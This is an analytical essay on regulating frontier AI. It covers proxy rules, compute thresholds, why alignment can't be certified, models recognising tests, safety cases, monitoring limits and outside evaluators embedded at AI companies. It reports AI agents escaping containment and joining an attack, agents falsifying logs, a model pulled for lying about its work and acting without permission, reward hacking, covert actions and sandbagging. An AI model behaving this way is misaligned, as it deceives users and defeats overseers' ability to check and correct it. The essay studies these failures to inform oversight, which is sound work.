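*The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes the general problem with such numbers. Legislators often can't write their purpose directly into a rule, so they use a proxy, and the rule fails when the proxy stops serving that purpose. The article borrows this idea from alignment research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to finish the course quickly. The agent earned more by driving in circles, hitting the same bonuses repeatedly and crashing into other boats. A company can likewise meet a rule's terms while defeating its purpose, whether or not it means to.

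A rule is overinclusive if it covers conduct its purpose doesn't require it to cover, and underinclusive if it misses conduct it should cover. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth", but it did not forbid the missiles the Soviet Union then developed, which entered an orbital path and came down before completing a circuit. In the United States, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated digital copying on the assumption that people would use digital tape recorders, and its definition excluded recordings on computer hard drives. The Act was obsolete within six years, when a court held that it didn't apply to an early MP3 player.

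Compute thresholds carry a similar risk because they are based on the expectation that capability comes mostly from larger training runs, just as the 1992 Act was based on the expectation that digital tape would succeed. A perplexity limit would depend even more narrowly on pretraining. LawAI's article recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and stating the purpose in the text of the law. Stating the purpose would help with compute thresholds, because an agency that knew whether a threshold was meant to cover dangerous models or leading companies would know whether to raise or lower it.

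None of these quantities measures alignment, and better drafting doesn't solve that. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a pretrained model and trains one to respect the limits of its instructions and the other to win by any means. Both come from the same pretraining run, so perplexity measured on that base model can't distinguish them. Their training compute may be identical too, and they could get the same score on a test of hacking ability. In OpenAI's test after the July attack, changing the instructions and software around the same weights made the model far less likely to attack outside systems, while its training compute and pretraining score stayed the same.

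The waiting period gives people time to examine a model, but it ends on a fixed date whatever they find, so it doesn't measure alignment either.

Capability still matters because it affects how much damage a misaligned model can do and how hard the misalignment is to detect. Pachocki expects that as log-perplexity falls towards 0.70, the main methods of checking alignment will degrade further and models will more often recognise that they are being tested. A capability threshold can therefore indicate roughly when closer checks become necessary, but not what they would find.

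### Using a crude line to decide whom to examine

A simple threshold can be worth using even if it misclassifies some cases. The LawAI article cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's comparison of "Speed Limit 55" with "drive safely". Some driving above 55 miles per hour is safe and some below it is dangerous, but drivers and police can apply the number easily.

A threshold can be less accurate if crossing it has milder consequences. If a developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP only has to test its model and report the results, wrongly flagging a harmless model wastes some money and staff time. If the developer has to stop training, the same mistake could lose it months of work and its position in the market. Regulators can therefore use a low, crude threshold to require testing, but they need a much better one to prohibit training. The EU AI Act already allows for errors in its compute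 threshold. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that does.

The defence is convincing for compute, which is easy to measure and available before training. The same reasoning would also let a regulator combine several imperfect measures and examine any model that crosses the threshold on any of them. A company that kept its model's perplexity high by shifting work to reinforcement learning might still exceed the compute threshold. Small models with unusual abilities would remain a problem, because those that crossed no threshold would not be examined.

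But the examination must determine whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, because the threshold can't. Under Amodei's fifth principle and OpenAI's second, a developer may continue only after showing that they are. A low threshold sends more models to an examiner who may have no reliable way to pass or fail them. If the examiner refuses whenever the evidence is uncertain, the crude threshold becomes a prohibition after all. If the examiner approves anyway, the developer meets the condition without anyone learning whether the model is aligned.

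## Whether a regulator can establish that a model is aligned

To certify a model, an official would have to establish that it is aligned, or at least safe enough for a stated use. Governments certify aircraft and drugs, but the methods they use depend on conditions that language models don't meet.

### Why a model differs from an aircraft or a drug

No one can calculate a language model's failure rate the way engineers calculate an airliner's, because a model has no separate parts with known failure rates. To satisfy aviation authorities, engineers usually try to keep any failure that would destroy an airliner rarer than one in a billion flight hours. That is too long to test in flight, so they measure how often each part fails and combine the rates. If two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion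 hours.

Regulators face a milder version of this problem with flight software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could show that such software fails as rarely as safety requires. Aviation authorities therefore rely heavily on checking how a company developed its software.

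A drug trial is a closer comparison, since researchers often judge a drug by its results without fully understanding how it works. But pharmacies sell the same molecule patients took in the trial, while AI developers replace their models every few months. Patients can also respond to knowing they are in a trial, so researchers give some of them a placebo and don't tell any of the patients who received it. A regulator would likewise have to keep a model from detecting that it was being tested.

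The tests also differ in aim from ordinary AI research, which mostly measures average performance. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), alignment researchers have to show that hazardous behaviour is absent, even when hostile users or unfamiliar conditions might bring it out. If a model scores 99.9 percent on a safety test, the 0.1 percent of cases it failed are therefore more informative than the score.

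Even if people agreed on what the model should do, or the law set only a narrow duty, the difficulties below would remain.

### The limits of proof

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, asks whether any procedure could certify alignment with the certainty of a mathematical proof. An ideal procedure would be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one), and tractable (the time it takes grows only moderately with the size of the system). Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three if alignment has to hold for an open-ended range of inputs.

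One obstacle is the difficulty of the calculation. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Computer scientists know no method that solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most believe that none exists. The limit is stricter for systems that can carry out any computation. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that whether such a system has a given property of behaviour is "undecidable", meaning that no program can answer the question correctly for every such system.

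The stronger result doesn't strictly apply to the models that companies sell, because they accept inputs of limited length and calculate with limited precision. Agarwal therefore treats the first result as the relevant one for them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The safety of a fixed, finite system is decidable, but in the worst case the calculation is far too long to finish. An inspector could in principle try every prompt, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens each.

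The other obstacle is a lack of evidence. Two systems can give the same answers to every question an inspector asks and still behave differently elsewhere. Agarwal's example is a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is above a cut-off, θ. Suppose the system counts as aligned if it answers "yes" to at least 95 percent of the possible numbers, which means θ must be 0.05 or less. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but they disagree only about numbers between 0.04 and 0.06. An inspector who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets "yes" every time from both. To avoid certifying the misaligned system, the inspector must reject the aligned one too.

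In this example, an inspector who knows the standard can distinguish the two systems with a single question by trying 0.05, and one who can read θ directly doesn't need to ask anything. Agarwal's proof assumes that the inspector learns about the system only from its answers. Methods that calculate from a network's weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once, and Agarwal's experiment used such a method. The network had two inputs and 32 hidden units, and was supposed to give an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. The method proved this for areas covering up to 49 percent of the region, but was inconclusive for areas of 64 percent or more. The network had been right on only 95 percent of a test grid, so it may actually have broken the rule somewhere in the larger areas.

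A lack of evidence therefore limits testing, and methods that read the weights are limited by how difficult the calculation is. Researchers can't yet read a frontier model's aims from its weights the way an inspector could read θ, so a regulator depends mostly on tests.

Großmann uses Agarwal's results to argue that nobody can certify alignment in general. He notes that they concern the worst case and don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to check. He still thinks the worst case is the right standard for a general guarantee, which must hold in rare and difficult situations too. One alternative is Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, which would combine a model of the world, a precise specification and a verifier to produce numerical safety guarantees. Großmann replies that such a guarantee is only as good as the model of the world.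 Building a good enough model is manageable for software that controls a pump but very demanding for an agent on the open internet.

A regulator who gives up one of the three properties can still get useful assurance.

| Property given up | What remains possible | Where it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | An exact proof, which may take extremely long | Small controllers and narrow classifiers |
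| Completeness | A proof for a stated range of inputs | Systems whose inputs stay within that range |
| Soundness | Statistical evidence from tests | Current frontier models |

Agarwal places all current alignment evaluations in the last row, and thinks anyone who makes a safety claim should specify which property they gave up, what the guarantee covers and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce forbidden content is based on the company's own set of prompts and guarantees nothing about how the model responds to others. A disclosure law could require developers to state these limits.

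### What a clean record proves

Statistical evidence can be strong, but ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of tests. Suppose that a model fails with the same unknown probability p on every action, and that it passes n independent tests without a failure. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

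The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers use the same formula, the "rule of three", to bound the rate of side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03 percent, so a model that takes a million actions a day could still fail 300 times a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures not excluded, at a million actions a day |
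|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 a day |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 a day |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 0.0000003% | 1 a year |

The real number of failures could be far lower, or zero. How much the bound matters depends on the kind of failure. A company could tolerate 300 false reports a day that a file has been saved, but not 300 break-ins. Großmann accepts that many uses don't need perfect behaviour, but he worries that rare failures add up at scale and that one failure can spread to other systems, as it did in July when about 700 agents joined an attack.

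The formula also assumes the tests are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 versions of each of 100 scenarios, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. This leaves the equivalent of about 198 independent tests, and the bound rises to 1.5 percent, or about 15,000 failures a day.

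Testers can do better than random sampling by searching for situations where a model is likely to fail. If a skilled team searches for months and finds nothing, that is much better evidence than 10,000 routine prompts. But no formula converts that evidence into a failure rate, because the result depends on how good the searchers were.

### Models that recognise a test

Every calculation above assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, breaks that assumption.

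The clearest early measurements come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user or deliberately doing badly on a test. In test situations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their chains of thought that they were probably in an alignment test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

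Anthropic reported the same problem later that month in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model's tests). In about 13 percent of its conversations with an automated auditor, the model expressed a suspicion that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, noticed so much evaluation awareness in an early version that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It therefore did not provide a formal assessment.

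The effect on a measured failure rate can be large. Suppose that a model fails 2 percent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured failure rate is

(1 − r) × 2%.

As r rises from zero to 90 percent, the measured failure rate falls from 2 to 0.2 percent, while the failure rate in use stays at 2 percent. A regulator who saw only the scores would conclude that the model had become ten times safer. Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may recognise some tests without saying so.

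Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real work. But more capable models are likely to notice smaller differences between a test and real work, and nobody can safely create a fully realistic opportunity to cause a disaster. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting levels at which this blocks further progress. Such a limit could distort the evidence, since a developer could meet it by training the model to stop writing about tests. The guidelines reduce this risk by recommending that automated graders never see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training can't directly reward or punish what the model writes there.

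### When passing the test becomes the law

Companies have a strong reason to pass legal tests, whether or not the product improves. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that switched on the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

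Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI developer could get a similar result without intending it. If the developer trains many versions of a model and keeps those that do best on a required test, it selects for anything that raises the score, including the ability to recognise the test.

Publishing the test can also raise scores. Großmann reports an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. People would write many such texts about a test with legal force, from official guidance to news reports, and later models would learn from them. The July agents similarly formed their expectations about the scorer from a published research paper. A regulator could keep the test secret, but then companies wouldn't know what the law required and outsiders couldn't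 judge whether the test was any good. A reasonable compromise is to publish the standard but keep the individual questions secret, as schools do with exams, though a model may still recognise the type of question.

A score can also improve simply because a model becomes more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared many language models' results on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general capability. Scores on several popular benchmarks mostly rose with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety. Other benchmarks were only weakly related to capability, and on some, such as a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models did worse. The paper recommended safety measures that don't simply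 rise with capability. This is good advice, but it doesn't help with evaluation awareness, which can raise the score on any test that a model recognises.

### A licence that unsafe developers would refuse

Some economists and computer scientists would change the incentive to cheat instead of trying to build a perfect test. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which a provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence that sets how much it may earn, depending on the evidence its system later produces. The regulator designs the licences so that a provider that doesn't meet the standard can't expect to recover the fee, while one that does can expect a profit. Providers know more about their own systems than the regulator does, so those that don't meet the standard should choose to stay out.

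In the simplest version, a provider pays a fee of 15 for a licence that lets it earn 250 if its system passes a statistical test and nothing if it fails. A non-compliant system must then have at most a 15/250 = 6 percent chance of passing, so that its provider expects to earn no more than the fee. A compliant provider with a 60 percent chance of passing expects to earn 150.

Singh and colleagues prove that licences of this kind can separate the two groups only if mixing non-compliant systems never produces a compliant one. Many sensible rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a law requires systems to refuse at least 75 percent of dangerous requests in biology and 75 percent in hacking. Model A refuses 100 percent in biology and 60 percent in hacking, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. But a provider that sends each request to A or B at random refuses 80 percent in both fields and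 passes, without improving either model. If the regulator changes the rule to exclude all such mixtures, it also excludes an honest provider whose single model refuses 80 percent in both fields, because the evidence looks the same.

This is a serious problem for checklists, because failing any one item makes a system non-compliant. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing separate minimums with a combined measure, such as a weighted average. In the example, the regulator could require a high average refusal rate across hacking and biology. But a high refusal rate in biology could then offset a dangerously low one in hacking, so the rule would be easier to enforce but would protect people less.

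The idea is most useful for products whose ordinary use produces plenty of evidence. The experiments of Singh and colleagues concern bird photographs and a simulated fairness rule, so they don't show that the idea would work for alignment. The mechanism also assumes that the evidence reflects how the system behaves in use, and that assumption is less safe when a model can tell that it is being tested. Finally, the licence controls developers through their earnings from a product, so it doesn't limit what a developer gains by using an unreleased model for its own research.

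### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case combines several kinds of evidence and has to include the reasons they support its conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that both companies and governments could use safety cases for frontier models, as the aviation and nuclear industries already do. Anthropic published sketches of such arguments in 2024. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and hoped for a clear, checkable argument that would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

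*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, distinguishes four arguments a developer can make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model would not try to cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. Inability is the easiest to support, because a model that makes a real effort at simple hacking tasks and fails probably can't carry out a difficult attack. But this argument stops working as models improve, and the developer must then rely more on its controls or on the model's alignment, for which the evidence is much weaker.

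On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the parts of the proposal in detail. The last column of the table adds the main way each part could fail.

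| Part | Evidence or procedure | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Agents and people review the training data, repair tasks that reward cheating and adjust the graders | They miss a flawed task, or the model behaves well only where a grader can see |
| Containment | Teams repeatedly attack the sandbox and the systems around it | A more capable model finds a flaw that the teams missed |
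| Monitoring | Monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and staff answer priority alerts within a set time | The model misbehaves in a new way, or the response comes too late |
| Dissent report | Another member of staff looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk independently | The critic depends on the same data and works for the same company |
| Senior review | Research and safety leaders and the chief scientist each have a veto | They all share an interest in finishing the model |

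The proposal has two features that an ordinary certificate lacks. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the affected training run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately begin a prepared plan to pause all affected runs. The approval therefore lasts only as long as its assumptions hold, which suits a technology that changes during training.

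The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. By November 18, OpenAI was describing a broader system, in which a safety review precedes each move from research to internal use and from internal use to public release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). OpenAI writes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it relies heavily on containment and trains frontier models without live internet access. Once a model has customers and tools, containment is looser and alignment matters more. A developer therefore has its strongest evidence during training, but the decision to release depends more on evidence about alignment, which is the hardest to obtain.

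Several weak layers of protection can together make a system safe, but only if they don't tend to fail together. Suppose that a model attempts something harmful in one run out of 100, that the sandbox fails to contain one such attempt in 100, and that the monitor misses one escape in 100. If these failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in one run out of a million. But a model that can escape the sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses half of all escapes, an undetected escape happens in one run out of 20,000, which is 50 times as often. A safety case therefore needs evidence about whether the layers tend to fail together, as well as about each layer.

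Safety cases have also failed in older industries. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work largely as paperwork. AI developers could easily make the same mistake, especially if the law requires a safety case and no one outside the company has the skill to challenge it.

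### How much monitoring can add

If tests before release can't exclude rare failures, a developer can monitor the model for them during use. The model is then doing real work, which removes part of the gap between tests and use. Großmann lists several reasons not to depend on monitoring. Monitors can miss behaviour that nobody anticipated, and they become less reliable when agents know they are being observed. Training a model against its monitor may teach it to hide misbehaviour. Researchers have also shown a theoretical limit by constructing models for which no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

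Even a very good monitor needs many people to review its alerts. Suppose that 300 of a model's million daily actions are harmful, and that the monitor catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It produces about 1,300 alerts a day, fewer than a quarter of them real, and misses three harmful actions. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 27 full-time reviewers. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful actions.

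A regulator should also be careful with the 99 percent figure, because a company can measure it only on misbehaviour it already knows about, such as examples from past incidents. The detection rate for unknown kinds of misbehaviour could be much lower, and a regulator could not tell this from any record of successful detections.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, alignment tests stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, less than two months after GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the new model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools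 and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said this case was separate from that of the models whose training it had paused after the escape earlier that month.

The decision shows that alignment tests can be useful without certifying anything. A lot of uncertainty remains after a model passes a thousand tests, but a developer has good reason to hold back a model that lies about its work in a substantial share of its tests. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends treating safety claims as conjectures that have to survive severe attempts to refute them. Evaluation awareness makes a failure even stronger evidence, because a model that recognises tests would tend to look better in them than it is.

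The case has limits as a precedent. The model misbehaved openly enough for its developer to notice during testing, and one that concealed the same tendencies might have passed. OpenAI chose the tests and made the decision itself. It also had a commercial reason for the decision, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A harder case would be a model that customers like but that fails a test for a danger they never see.

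OpenAI also hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and build later versions of GPT-6 from it. If one of these passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, it may be more honest, or it may have learned to deceive in ways the tests don't detect. The company could get some evidence by running a second set of tests only after training ends. If a model improves greatly on the first set and hardly at all on the second, the training has probably just taught it to pass the first set.

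A legislator could turn OpenAI's decision into a rule by forbidding the release of any model that does clearly worse than its predecessor on agreed alignment tests. Officials could apply it without deciding whether either model was aligned. But the rule would permit whatever faults the first model in the series had, and each new model could be slightly worse than the last without breaking it. The regulator would also need to compare new models with a fixed baseline and replace the tests whenever models learned to recognise them.

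## Inspecting the companies from inside

A regulator that can't certify a model can still examine how its developer trains it, uses it and responds when it misbehaves. Most of this happens out of public view, often months before customers get the model. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both companies have since begun to do so, on very different terms.

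### Why a check at release comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using it internally for months. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during this internal deployment. A misaligned model could start running outside the company's controls, or corrupt the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, which a test of the model can't reveal. For example, the company's monitors may not cover every use of the model.

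An inspector would need at least four kinds of evidence from inside the company.

| Evidence | What it includes | What an inspector could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Tasks, graders and saved versions of the model | Whether training rewards cheating, and when a bad habit began |
| Internal deployment | The models in use, their permissions and the monitoring of their work | How much damage a misaligned model could do before anyone noticed |
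| Incident logs | Alerts, and what staff did about them | Whether misbehaviour is rare, and whether anyone acts on it |
| Security of the weights | Who can copy the weights, and from where | Whether a thief, or the model itself, could get them out |

Without access to a company's logs, outsiders learn about incidents only when the company discloses them or someone takes it to court. California sued OpenAI in November, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in the lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An inspector with the company's logs could check that number and see how serious each incident was.

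### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. He wants them to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of the training process as well as the finished models.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving employee-level access to a six-member team from METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team's members have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and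 details of the models' architecture.

METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. The August investigators at OpenAI had weaker terms, because OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their text.

Only METR has this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish freely. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A company can therefore truthfully say that outsiders have evaluated its model even if it controlled what they could publish.

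Amodei's list of duties does not include stopping a model. If METR found a dangerous training run, it could warn Anthropic's management and the public, but management would decide whether to continue. Even under the legislation Amodei proposed in November, evaluators could only supply evidence to the agency or licensed tester with the power to block a model.

### OpenAI's four assessments

Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise on September 12. Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's seven principles gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly accept such delays, because a published flaw helps attackers until someone repairs it. The case for delay is weaker when an assessor finds that a model deceives its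 users, especially if the company could release the model during the delay.

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with restricted contact with staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
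| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment has the most detailed public terms. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will send six people to look for models' attempts to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. It will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

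The restrictions on conversations are more troubling. Apollo may not publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI also approves in advance which employees the assessors can talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. These rules would give an employee who wanted to report a manager's decision good reason to keep quiet.

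Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed have also criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One said outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access the week he left. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standard yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

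Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but says they don't fulfil the promise. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the first duty on Amodei's list. He is right about that, although METR's assessment could still produce useful evidence. OpenAI decides which run METR sees, but METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring results, so it may be able to trace when a bad behaviour began.

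### The comparison with banks

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Evaluators and examiners both read internal records, talk to staff and can notice trouble before it harms the public. In the United States, bank examiners' findings are confidential, but the agencies they work for can order a bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. METR, by contrast, can publish its findings about Anthropic but can't order the company to do anything.

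Koonin thinks the comparison with banks overlooks why banks obey their supervisors. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, so it can't avoid supervision. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its models for anyone to use. National supervisors also have no authority over developers in other countries. Koonin still supports supervising AI companies within a country's borders.

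The threat to leave is less convincing than Koonin suggests. A frontier company depends on enormous data centres, and a government could make supervision a condition of selling to its citizens, wherever the company was based. Publishing the weights would be easier than leaving, but the company would give away much of what it sells. Koonin's point about foreign developers is stronger, since domestic inspections cannot reach them.

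Banks have also escaped strict supervision without leaving the country. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could choose between federal supervisors funded by fees from the firms they supervised. Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, and Congress later abolished that office. AI companies now have more freedom than Countrywide did, because they choose their evaluators and negotiate terms with each one.

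Even a bank that cannot escape its supervisors can fail. In its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Inspectors who can only observe would have even less chance of preventing such a failure.

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objects that the AI teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

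A small team is more likely to find common problems than rare ones. If 1 percent of a company's internal agent runs contain serious misbehaviour, a team that reads 200 randomly chosen runs has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.99^200) of finding at least one that does. If only one run in a thousand contains it, the chance falls to 18 percent. These figures assume that the team recognises misbehaviour when it reads it. If the company selects the runs, reading 200 may reveal nothing. A small team with free access can therefore find common problems more reliably than a large team that sees only what the company chooses.

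### What outside examinations have found

On July 28, a day before its staff arrived at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, METR published its view of what such investigations require. According to The Decoder, METR's requirements were the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches through the training data for similar behaviour. The investigators got transcripts and answers from staff, but could not run the research model. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repetition.

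OpenAI initially invited Wijk and colleagues for two days. It invited them back twice in August, after they raised questions about how it had selected the data and noted that the data were incomplete. The additional time allowed them to correct at least one substantial misunderstanding. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was a stage of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually for one that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

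Six days was still very little time for three people to review about 1,300 transcripts. Working eight hours a day, they could have spent less than seven minutes on each, even if they had done nothing else. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the AI agents that did most of the reading often produced analyses that were wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The investigators still found that agents had falsified part of the record, always on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. An inspector therefore can't just trust a company's logs, even if the company has handed over everything.

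METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of its monitoring system from July 21 to August 11. The researchers worked under escort with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses they found, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. In an earlier, similar exercise at Anthropic, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the company's monitoring and security and also found new vulnerabilities. Since one or two outsiders found these problems in three weeks, the companies' own checks were probably missing a good deal.

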